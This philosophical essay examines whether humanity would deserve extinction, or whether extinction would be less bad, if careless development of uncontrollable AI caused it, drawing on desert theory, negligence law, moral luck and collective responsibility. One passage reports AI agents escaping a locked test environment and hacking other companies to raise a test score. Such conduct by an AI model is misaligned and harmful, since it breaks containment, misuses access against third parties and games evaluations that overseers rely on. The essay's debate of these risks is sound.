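# Whether collective negligence could make human extinction less bad or deserved

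## The claim that a careless humanity would deserve extinction, and the ideas it rests on

The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, uses the term "existential ethics" for the study of whether human extinction would be good or bad and whether causing it would be right or wrong. Much of the writing in this field considers what would be lost if humanity went extinct. In ordinary conversation, people sometimes make a different claim, that humanity would deserve extinction if it destroyed itself through carelessness, for instance by rushing to build an artificial intelligence (AI) that it could not control.

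The idea also has older and broader forms. The philosopher Todd May opens a book on whether humans should go extinct by imagining a world congress of animals that judges humanity. According to Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, the animals might well condemn humans to the fate that humans are bringing on so many of them. The simplest statement of the idea is in *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The last of its six arguments, "Retributivism", is that humanity has done terrible things and, as a species, deserves to go extinct as punishment. The two-sentence entry cites the Holocaust, slavery and the World Wars, but doesn't say who would be punished or why extinction would be a proportionate punishment. The poster finds four of the other arguments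 more plausible, but thinks that real advocates of extinction most often cite this one and the argument from damage to nature.

Atrocities are not blunders, though. The version about AI keeps the sentence and swaps the crime for a much lesser one.

### Four claims and one argument

Someone who says "we'd deserve it" could mean any of these:

- Humanity would deserve extinction, because extinction would fit what humanity did.
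- Extinction would be less bad because humanity deserved it.
- Extinction would be less bad for some other reason connected with the mistake. Perhaps a species careless enough to destroy itself would have made a mess of its future anyway, so that less of value goes missing.
- Humanity would have lost its right to complain about its end, or to resist it.

A person can easily hold one of these ideas without the others. A judge may believe that a burglar deserves two years in prison and still regard the sentence as purely bad, something the state should avoid if it could prevent burglary some other way. A smoker who ignored decades of warnings may have no complaint against anyone about her lung cancer, but few people would say she deserves it, and nobody thinks she must refuse treatment. In an essay for Literary Hub, May describes a "moral hanging", the position of a person who has done something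 very bad, cannot undo it, and will go on doing it for as long as they live. In May's view, ending that person's future is then the right thing to do. May remarks in passing that whether the person deserves it is another question.

The claim that extinction would be less bad because humanity deserved it needs the most support. It takes five steps:

1. Serious negligence caused the extinction. (Test case: the race to build advanced AI.)
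2. Humanity committed that negligence as a group, and not merely some of the people in it. (Test case: climate change.)
3. What the group deserves, its members deserve too. (Test case: punished nations and cities.)
4. Extinction is a fitting penalty. (Test case: harm to animals.)
5. An outcome that people deserve is less bad than the same outcome would be if they did not deserve it. (Test case: a thought experiment about Hitler catching a cold.)

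The first four steps lead only to the conclusion that extinction would be deserved. The further claim that it would be less bad depends entirely on step 5, which is a form of axiological retributivism. This is the view that an outcome can be better in itself because a wrongdoer suffers as they deserve. Many people believe something like this. An archived version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* describes it as an everyday conviction that it is good for a person to get what she deserves, even when that is punishment.

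Comparing extinction by asteroid strike, careless accident and universal childlessness helps show whether the cause of extinction could matter for reasons unrelated to what humanity deserves. Two other cases, planned replacement by AI and replacement by a carelessly built AI, are relevant to successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

### What it takes to deserve something

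In philosophy, desert is what a person or group merits, good or bad, because of what they did or are like. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* divides a desert claim into who deserves something, what they deserve, and the "desert base", the feature that makes them deserve it. For example, a student deserves a high grade for excellent work, and the victim of an industrial accident deserves compensation from a negligent employer. Here, humanity is the deserver, extinction is what it supposedly deserves, and negligence is the base.

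Being entitled to something is different from deserving it. If a rich man leaves everything to a grandchild who treated him with contempt, the grandchild is legally entitled to the money but does not deserve it. No law makes extinction the penalty for anything, so the claim about humanity must be about what it deserves.

Not every fact about a person can be a desert base. An innocent man does not deserve punishment, even if punishing him would have excellent consequences. By the same reasoning, any relief that human extinction might bring to forests and battery hens cannot make humans *deserve* to go extinct. It could only count in favour of extinction on other grounds.

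Some philosophers explain the innocent man's case with a responsibility principle, which says that people deserve something on a given basis only if they are responsible for having that basis. The principle has well-known counterexamples. Diners poisoned by a restaurant's spoiled food deserve compensation, an insulted person deserves an apology, and a sick child deserves care, though none of them is responsible for what happened. But in each case the person deserves a benefit, so these examples don't support the claim that people can deserve a *harm* for something they had no part in. The diners' case is also awkward for the desert argument because the restaurant's negligence gives a claim to the people it hurt.

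On a widely held view, nobody deserves punishment for a crime before committing it. On that view, humanity cannot already deserve extinction for an AI disaster that has not happened. Accidental extinction would also not be a punishment, because nobody would be imposing it. Humanity might still deserve it, since some claims about what people deserve don't require anyone to provide it. For example, people say that a friend who has had a run of misfortune deserves some good luck, without meaning from anyone in particular.

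### Negligence, recklessness and blame

Negligence is failing to take the care that others could reasonably expect, without being aware of the risk, as when a tenant goes out and forgets a pan on the stove. Recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustified risk, as when the tenant remembers the pan at the front door but leaves anyway because a film is about to start. Culpability is the degree to which someone is properly to blame, and most people would blame the tenant more for ignoring the pan than for forgetting it.

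The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, makes the same distinction. A reckless person "consciously disregards" a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person should be aware of such a risk and is not. Both require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so ordinary absent-mindedness may not qualify. The Code also has two more serious grades, acting knowingly, when a person is practically certain of the result, and acting purposely, when the result is the aim. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks negligence as the least serious of the four. Negligence is enough for few major crimes other than homicide, and Open Casebook warns that it may be unjust to punish people for what they should have known rather than for what they knew.

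So the desert argument, as people usually put it, asks for the heaviest penalty imaginable on the lightest of the four grades of blame.

A defender of the argument may answer that "negligence" is too weak a charge. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Hiltzik, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left the AI company Anthropic after a few months, wrote that those who make AI "earnestly believe" it may kill everyone before the decade is over. The headline of *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, in Tom's Hardware, included the accusation that AI companies are "gambling with our lives", which is a charge of recklessness. Step 1 can still stand, because under the Model Penal Code proof of recklessness suffices wherever proof of negligence would. But the charge then applies to fewer people, since someone who has never thought about the risk cannot be reckless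 about it.

A person can knowingly run a large risk without being reckless. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which follows the Model Penal Code on this point, gives the example of a surgeon, who may create a substantial risk for a proper purpose. An AI developer could offer a similar defense, and its success would depend on the purpose and the odds.

### Bad outcomes, wrong acts and two parts of extinction

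"Bad" describes outcomes and "wrong" describes acts. An earthquake that kills a thousand people is bad even though nobody has done wrong, and a drunk driver who gets home without harming anyone has still done wrong. Extinction through negligence would involve both a wrong and a bad outcome, and the carelessness would make the conduct worse than an innocent mistake. The desert argument holds that the same carelessness also makes the outcome less bad. These claims are consistent, but the fact that someone is at fault for an outcome does not by itself show that the outcome matters less.

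How much less bad negligence could make extinction depends on why extinction is bad. Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, much as one might distinguish dying from being dead. Going extinct is the process by which humans die out, including any suffering and early death it involves, and being extinct is the lasting absence of humans afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad to the extent that it hurt people or cut their lives short against their will. People disagree about whether anything else would make extinction bad, and Torres sorts their views into three families.

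Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. Further-loss views hold that being extinct is an additional loss, for example of future lives or of art and science. Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than humanity continuing to exist, even if most ways of getting there are wrong.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the difference at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before. As the Effective Altruism Forum's article *Derek Parfit* explains, the disagreement is over which step is bigger. Most people think it is the step from peace to 99%, but Parfit thought it was the step from 99% to 100%.

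With a population of eight billion, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people and the total war kills 80 million more. An equivalence theorist who counts only deaths will find the step from peace to the 99% war 99 times as bad as the step from there to total war. Such a theorist can also count the despair of people who know that nobody will come after them, since that is suffering too. A further-loss theorist also counts everyone who would have descended from the 80 million. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people would still be to come if humanity lasted another ten million years at a steady population of about five billion, with lifetimes of a hundred years. That is over sixty thousand times the number now alive. Parfit also described people who would reach his verdict for a different reason. For them, the loss would lie in the sciences, the arts and moral progress,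 whose highest achievements are still ahead.

Pro-extinctionists say that human extinction would make things better, but they seldom favor causing it through nuclear war. David Benatar, for example, argues that coming into existence always harms the person who does so, and he accepts extinction only through people ceasing to have children. His reason is concern for those who would otherwise be born, not a belief that humanity deserves extinction.

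Suppose step 5 is true. On an equivalence view, desert could only make the suffering and early deaths of the people alive at the end, guilty or not, less bad. On a further-loss view that counts future lives, extinction is bad mostly because people who would have been born later never will be. Those people were not negligent, so it is hard to see how anyone else's desert could make that loss less bad.

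### Who "humanity" is

The word "humanity" changes meaning in these arguments more than it seems to. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, starts from the dictionary sense, all living human beings. In that sense, humanity goes extinct when the last *Homo sapiens* dies. Three imaginary cases challenge this definition, because the species survives in each of them and yet many people would say that humanity was over. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everyone lives a wretched life.

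One response is to identify humanity with the human capacities to reason, make art and science, and flourish, but this implies that humanity could continue without any humans. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes on threats to human survival, accepts this and defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue for giving great weight to the far future, count as human any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Finneron-Burns thinks humanity requires both human bodies and these capacities, and admits that anyone who holds this view must explain why bodies matter. One explanation she offers is that it matters to us, even if not from an impartial standpoint, that our own kind does these things.

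Two people can therefore both want humanity to survive but want incompatible futures. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) discusses an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated at length over whether the human race should survive, said yes, and immediately added that he wanted it to be radically transformed into something immortal.

The desert argument can rely on the same ambiguity. In step 2, "humanity" must mean people who could have acted differently, which leaves out infants and everyone not yet born. In step 4 it means the whole species, since that is what extinction ends. Finneron-Burns observes that if humanity is something beyond individual humans, its good can conflict with theirs, as when people now alive must give up comforts so that the species lasts longer. Humanity's blame might likewise differ from that of individual humans. And if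 "humanity" includes AI descendants, as it can for Greaves and MacAskill, then an AI of the right kind could kill all eight billion human beings without making humanity extinct, so the penalty in step 4 would not have been imposed.

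## The race to build advanced AI: who would be negligent

Suppose several companies race to build an AI far more capable than any human, one succeeds before anybody knows how to control it, and the AI kills everyone. This is roughly what people picture when they say humanity would have deserved extinction. What the AI would do with the planet afterwards is a separate matter. Their argument starts from the claim that serious negligence caused the extinction, and any negligence must be somebody's. Whether a particular person was at fault depends on what they could have done, how much it would have reduced the danger, and how great a burden it would have been.

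### The Hand formula

American courts have a well-known way of putting those quantities together. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with her cargo of flour. The bargee, who might have saved her, had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

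B < P × L

Hand thought that keeping a man aboard during working hours was a small burden in a crowded wartime harbor, so the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss.

If the AI race has, for illustration, a 1% chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, P × L is 80 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War. Around 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might save some of them. If a year's delay means losing medical advances that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the burden is 6 million lives, plus a year of whatever else AI would have brought. With 80 million expected deaths against 6 million, not waiting looks negligent.

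That calculation is flawed because a year's delay would not remove the whole risk. The burden should be weighed against only the part of the risk that the delay removes. The table shows the result for three sizes of reduction and two burdens. The larger burden is based on the assumption that AI would have prevented every death in the world that year, which is about as favorable to the developers as possible.

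| Risk removed by a year's delay | Expected lives saved | If delay costs 6 million lives | If delay costs 60 million lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point (all of it) | 80 million | Negligent not to delay | Negligent not to delay |
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | Negligent not to delay | Not negligent |
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | Not negligent | Not negligent |

The break-even points are 0.075 and 0.75 percentage points. So even someone who accepts the 1% figure has to ask what people would do with the extra year. Hard work on controlling AI might cut the risk a lot, but the risk might not fall at all if everyone stockpiled chips and then resumed the race.

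People disagree about every input. On probability, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, describes experts as split between a 2–20% chance and a 90%+ chance of AI destroying civilization. Soares remarks that a bridge would close at once if engineers disagreed like that about it. Other experts put the chance near zero. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects to treating it as a fixed number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He may well be right, but this hardly helps a careless developer's defence, because precautions are worth more when care can reduce the risk.

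The loss is 8 billion lives if we count only people now alive. A further-loss view also counts future people. On Sagan's figure of 500 trillion, cutting the risk of extinction by even one in a billion would be worth 500,000 lives, so the formula would require almost any precaution against it.

The burden is disputed largely because of China. Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". On slowing down rather than pausing, Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States may lose little or no speed overall, because its main advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power, which matters much more than a few months' lead in research.

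### What developers and governments knew by late 2026

The leaders of the main laboratories couldn't claim to be unaware of the danger. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, argued in TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. A year later, current and former employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that losing control of AI could result in human extinction, and that AI companies and governments had acknowledged such risks. In January 2026 Amodei wrote, in an essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

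The warnings became more concrete on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

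A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures by the next day. The signatories warned that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both their companies endorsed the letter. Dean Ball, a senior OpenAI employee who also signed, said that failing to have a plan for slowing down "would be negligent".

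The signatories didn't all believe the same thing. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied out their 70 public comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not believe the pace was dangerous yet, but that it could become so. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that made existential risks "much more likely".

In September, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws called on the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe resulting from "their rush" (New York State Assembly, 2026). On September 12, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). On September 29, AI executives signed an accord at the White House that provided for independent audits but was voluntary (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign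 voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

On November 30 Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI could be used to improve itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or release. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter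 AI". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

Eleven weeks after the September appeals, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks.

### Recklessness, or a trap?

These people were all aware of the risk. If the AI leaders' conduct was unjustified, then under the Model Penal Code they were reckless, which is worse than negligent. Their defense, like the surgeon's, has to be that taking the risk was justified.

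Amodei argues that a careful company at the front of the field can lead others to adopt better practices, making AI safer than if the company didn't exist. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His argument depends on whether the benefit of the company's example outweighs the harm of that acceleration, which nobody can test directly because we can't observe how the past few years would have gone without Anthropic.

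A simpler defense is that the developers are stuck in what Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma. With two laboratories, each can race or slow down. The best outcome for each is to race while the other slows down, and the worst is to slow down while the other races. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race.

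Developers have two excuses for not slowing down, and the much weaker one is that a rival would take the market. Negligence concerns harm to other people, so a haulage firm can't defend its bald tires by pointing out that its competitors save money the same way. Hand also dealt with this excuse in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugs without working radios had missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but Hand still found the tugs at fault because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a sensible precaution.

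The better excuse is that slowing down alone would not make anyone safer. A radio protects the tug that carries it whether or not other tugs have one, but if one laboratory stops, another may build the same system a few months later. In that case, stopping removes no risk, and the laboratory is not negligent under the Hand formula if it continues. But this excuse works only if the reduction in risk is very close to zero. A pause that cut the risk of extinction by only 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation, and no ordinary business loss would outweigh that.

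A laboratory that can't usefully stop alone can still press for rules that bind everyone, and by November 2026 several were doing so. That counts in their favor, but less so if they helped to start the race, since they would then share responsibility for the competition that makes it hard to stop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't.

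### From chief executives to children

The chief executives bear the most blame, because they know about the risk, they decide how fast their companies move, and governments listen to them. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that some developers want AI to replace humanity, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Anyone who built an AI for that reason would be causing extinction on purpose rather than through negligence.

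A senior scientist whose ideas bring the dangerous system forward by six months contributes a good deal to the danger. A junior engineer whom the company could replace in a week contributes very little by staying, though the same is true of thousands of others. Some researchers work on making AI safe, and might add to the danger by leaving. Scholz can't be accused of inattention, because he saw the danger and said so publicly. Whether he should also have resigned depends on what he could do by staying.

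Investors supply the money that makes the race possible. A venture capitalist who demands faster releases is in much the same position as an executive, but a teacher whose pension fund holds a few technology shares has probably never had a choice about that investment.

Only officials can make all the companies in a country slow down together, so they can't use a laboratory's best excuse, which is that its rivals would carry on without it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the American vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability can make companies careful about harms they could later be sued for, but after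 an extinction there would be no plaintiffs or courts. Officials do have a version of this excuse at the international level, because one country's restraint may achieve little if another presses on.

Most voters can do little more than vote. American voters sent a message in the 2026 midterm elections that they were "unhappy about AI" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Users pay for the technology, but one canceled subscription would not change when advanced AI is built.

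That leaves most of humanity. A farmer in Malawi who has never heard of OpenAI had no precaution to omit, so the formula has no value for B. About two billion people are under 15. Yudkowsky wrote that the dead would include "children who did not choose this and did not do anything wrong", which seems hard to dispute. Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI staff together numbered about 26,000, or roughly three in every million people. Even if all of them were at fault, along with ten thousand times as many investors, officials and voters, more than 95% of humanity would not be. Whether humanity as a whole could be at fault when most of its members are not depends on whether it is an agent.

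Some people would dismiss this entire list of suspects because they think the extinction risk is not real. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, and that an intelligent machine would have no such drive unless someone built it in. If they are right, P is about zero and racing is not negligent with respect to extinction, though it might be with respect to hacking or fraud. If AI does kill everyone, they will have been wrong, but that doesn't make them negligent, because a person can be wrong after weighing the evidence carefully. A developer who never looked at the evidence, or who dismissed it because the work paid well, fits the definition of negligence better than Altman or Amodei does.

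### Whether negligent people are to blame at all

People have long disagreed about whether someone who was unaware of a risk can deserve blame for running it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought so. In a 1961 essay he described a workman mending a roof in a busy town who throws rubble into the street without checking whether anyone is below. On Hart's view, "I just didn't think" is a poor excuse if the workman had the normal ability to stop and think and a fair chance to use it. We blame people who could have controlled their tempers and didn't, and Hart saw no reason to treat attention differently.

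Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan reject this in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), written with Stephen Morse. They imagine parents who start a small child's bath before a dinner party, go down to meet the guests and forget about the child, who drowns. They argue that once the bath had slipped the parents' minds, the parents could not choose to remember it, however good their memory was in general. Alexander and Ferzan also doubt that the "reasonable person" of negligence law is a usable standard. A person with exactly the parents' thoughts would have done what they did, a person who knew everything would have saved the child, and Alexander and Ferzan see no principled place to stop between the two.

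The best reply is probably in George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009). In Sher's example, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot car while she sorts out a quarrel at her children's school, and forgets it for hours. She didn't choose to forget, but her forgetting came from the habits of attention and concern that make her the person she is, whereas a stroke would merely have happened to her. It also fell short of what others could expect of her. Sher thinks these two facts are enough to make her responsible. A skeptic will answer that she didn't choose those habits either.

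Gideon Rosen argues in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that if I do wrong out of ignorance, I am to blame only if I am to blame for being ignorant. I am to blame for my ignorance only if I earlier failed to inform myself and am to blame for that failure. If I didn't realize then that I needed to find out more, I am to blame for the failure only if I am to blame for that earlier ignorance, and so on. So I am to blame only if at some point I knew I was doing wrong and did it anyway, and Rosen thinks we can seldom be confident that this happened. Hart and Sher would stop the argument at its first step, since they think some ignorance is blameworthy in itself.

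In the AI race, this dispute matters most for people who never thought about the risk, such as an official who didn't read the briefing. Alexander and Ferzan would excuse that official unless he realized that he might be ignoring something dangerous. They would blame an executive who believed there was a 5% chance of killing everyone and went ahead for the sake of market share. Rosen's argument might excuse even the executive, if he sincerely believed that going ahead was right, since Rosen applies it to moral as well as factual ignorance. That conclusion is hard to accept, and some philosophers take results of this kind as a reason to reject the argument.

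### Equally careless, and still alive

On November 9, 1979, screens at the headquarters of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile strike on its way. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote afterwards that such false alerts were not rare and that there was "a complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

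Suppose a nuclear war that night would have killed everyone, though it might not have. The complacency was the same whether or not the officers caught the error in time, and the people who survived had done nothing to deserve better than the people who would have died. So if carelessness alone is enough to make humanity deserve extinction, humanity deserved it in 1979 and went on deserving it after the alarm ended. Few people who say "we'd deserve it" about AI would say that humanity deserved extinction on the morning of November 10.

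Philosophers call the general problem moral luck, after a pair of papers by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel in 1976. In Nagel's example, a parent leaves the bath running with the baby in it, remembers, and runs upstairs. If the baby has drowned, the parent has done something terrible, and if not, the parent has only been careless. Which of these happens is outside the parent's control. Nagel thought we believe both that people are answerable only for what they control and that results matter to blame, and that we can't easily give up either belief.

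A defender of the desert argument could say that humanity deserves extinction only if its carelessness causes it. The law similarly punishes a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian more severely than one who gets home safely. But the harm that raises the driver's penalty falls on somebody else. In the extinction case the harm and the penalty are the same event, so people would deserve to die because they had died. If two climbers forget to check their ropes and only one falls, nobody thinks he deserved to fall because he fell.

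## Climate change: whether humanity is a group that can be blamed

Step 2 of the desert argument requires humanity itself to have been negligent, and the fault of some executives, investors and officials is not enough to establish that. Philosophers have debated whether humanity can be at fault most fully over climate change, where almost nobody intends any harm and one person's emissions make very little difference. In 1992 the world's governments agreed to prevent dangerous climate change, and people have burned more fossil fuel since then than in all of earlier history, so it is natural to say that humanity knew about the danger and carried on. People would probably say the same after an AI disaster.

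Blaming a group is sometimes shorthand for blaming each of its members. In *Collective Responsibility* (1968), the philosopher D. E. Cooper gives the example of a schoolmaster who blames the Third Form for his grey hair, meaning that Johnny, Mike, Charlie and the rest each contributed to it. If "humanity did it" is shorthand in this sense, it is false, because most people have played no part in the race to build AI and many of the poorest have emitted almost no greenhouse gas. The argument that humanity deserves extinction therefore depends on humanity bearing blame that does not fall on each of its members, which philosophers call non-distributive blame.

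### What makes a company an agent

An oil company can decide to close a power plant, but the commuters on a station platform can't decide anything as a group. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that an agent needs something that works as beliefs, something that works as goals, and the ability to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. To be responsible for what it does, it must also be able to judge right and wrong and act on that judgment, have access to the relevant information, and control its own choices. List thinks companies, courts and states can meet these conditions because they are organised in a way that crowds are not.

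A group's view can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose a company's three directors agree that it should close a coal plant if the plant does serious harm and the company can afford to lose it.

| | Does the plant do serious harm? | Can the company afford to close it? | Should it close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
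| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two reasons and acts on the result, it will close the plant, although two of the three directors would keep it open. If it votes only on closure, it will keep the plant open while officially accepting both reasons for closing it. A board that wants a consistent policy needs a rule for such cases. List and his co-author Philip Pettit use such examples to argue that a group can have a mind of its own, meaning that nobody can work out its views by counting its members' views. The board can also respond to reasons. If a regulator complains about the plant, the directors can discuss the complaint and decide whether to change their policy.

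List's example of a blameworthy company is the operator of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. List thinks the company itself could be blamed. He contrasts this with a freak stampede in a town centre, where the pedestrians, the police and the local government did nothing wrong. The pedestrians are too loose a collection to be responsible as a group.

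Humanity looks much more like the pedestrians. It has no decision procedure. Even if five billion people agreed on something, no rule would make their opinion humanity's decision. People's beliefs and aims conflict, and nobody is responsible for combining them into a single policy, as the directors are. A warning addressed to humanity reaches only particular people and organisations, each of which responds for itself.

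The United Nations comes closer, and may well be an agent, because it has a charter, a budget and voting rules. However, its General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations, and any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto a binding decision there. The climate negotiations have even less structure. The countries taking part have never agreed on general voting rules, so they decide by consensus, and a few determined governments can hold up the rest. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own emissions target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has twice announced its withdrawal from the agreement.

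Even a much stronger United Nations would be an organisation of states, and its failures would belong to it, just as the ferry company's failures belonged to the company. Bill Wringe is one of the philosophers most willing to say that humanity has obligations. But in *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations* (2014), he doubts whether any existing body gives humanity a political structure, though he allows that a world state or a federation of all states could.

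If only agents can be blamed, humanity can't be. Some people will find this perverse, because it seems to excuse humanity on the grounds that it is too disorganised to decide anything.

### Blaming a group that has no decision procedure

Cooper's main example is a tennis club that has had to close. The committee tried hard, and the members paid their subscriptions promptly and came to the socials until these proved miserable. Everyone made an effort to be friendly, but the club had no *esprit de corps*. Someone who knew the club well might blame it for its closure without blaming any member. Cooper compares this to a stew, which can be delicious even though none of its ingredients is delicious by itself.

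On his account, the club fell below the standard for clubs because most clubs with similar money and courts would have stayed open, even if this one could not have avoided closing. It is difficult to apply that test to humanity because nobody has ever seen another species discover coal or build an AI. A species that destroyed itself would fall below the standard if nine civilisations in ten survived such discoveries, but it would be normal if none did. A critic could instead measure humanity against what eight billion sensible and cooperative people would do, but no group close to that size has ever met such a standard.

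Cooper's kind of blame is also rather mild. He thinks we can likewise say it is the party's fault if every new guest turns gloomy within minutes, and presumably nobody would want to punish the guests for that. He was not even sure that it makes sense to speak of punishing nations.

In a 1970 paper, Virginia Held asked whether complete strangers could be to blame as a group. In her example, seven people are sitting in a subway car. One of them attacks the smallest and, over several minutes, strangles him while the other five watch. None of the five could stop the attacker alone, but any two of them very probably could, without serious injury. Held thinks we would blame the five for failing to act as a group. She adds that where strangers can't act effectively without organising first, they may be "responsible for not acting to transform the collection into an organized group" (quoted in Schmid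 2016, *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*).

This second idea is more useful for climate change, because halting global warming requires a great deal of organisation, and people have had decades to organise.

Held argues that if the passengers are to blame as a group, each of them is to blame, though perhaps to very different degrees. Schmid objects with the example of a passenger who calls the police, tries to catch the others' eyes and asks aloud whether anyone will help, while the others all look away. The passengers have still failed to act as a group, and she is a member of that group, but it would be absurd to give her even a small share of the blame. Schmid concludes that a group's failure need not be the failure of everyone in it.

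For Schmid, the failure belongs to the passengers as a group because they are aware of it together. They must at least be attending to the same thing, each knowing that the others see it too. Five people in a subway car can easily meet this condition, but eight billion people can't when they learn of a danger in different decades, from contradictory sources, or not at all.

Knudsen (2023), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, would also distinguish the strangers in Held's subway car from humanity as a whole. On his view, different kinds of group can be responsible in different ways. A mob with no decision procedure may still express a shared hatred, because its members work one another up, and we can reasonably despise the mob for it. Held's strangers can understand that someone needs them and adjust to what the others do, so we can resent them for standing by. But when people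 merely do similar things side by side, we can only blame them individually. Most carbon emitters seem to be in this position. Knudsen quotes T. M. Scanlon's charge that attributing attitudes to a group with no decision procedure is "just stereotyping". He rejects that charge in the case of mobs, with some justification, but it applies rather well to someone who calls humanity greedy.

### Whether humanity could have a duty

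Humanity might also be to blame if it had a duty to prevent climate change and broke that duty.

Wringe argues for such duties using the example of a person starving in a drought in a failed state. Her neighbours are starving too, and her government can't help. If she still has a right to food, somebody must have a duty to see that she gets it. Wringe assigns that duty to the world's whole population, the "obligation-bearer of last resort". The same argument could be made for someone whose home island is going under the sea. One objection is that the world's population is not an agent. Wringe replies that it could become one, and that until then a collective duty only needs some agents to answer for it, which the group's members can do.

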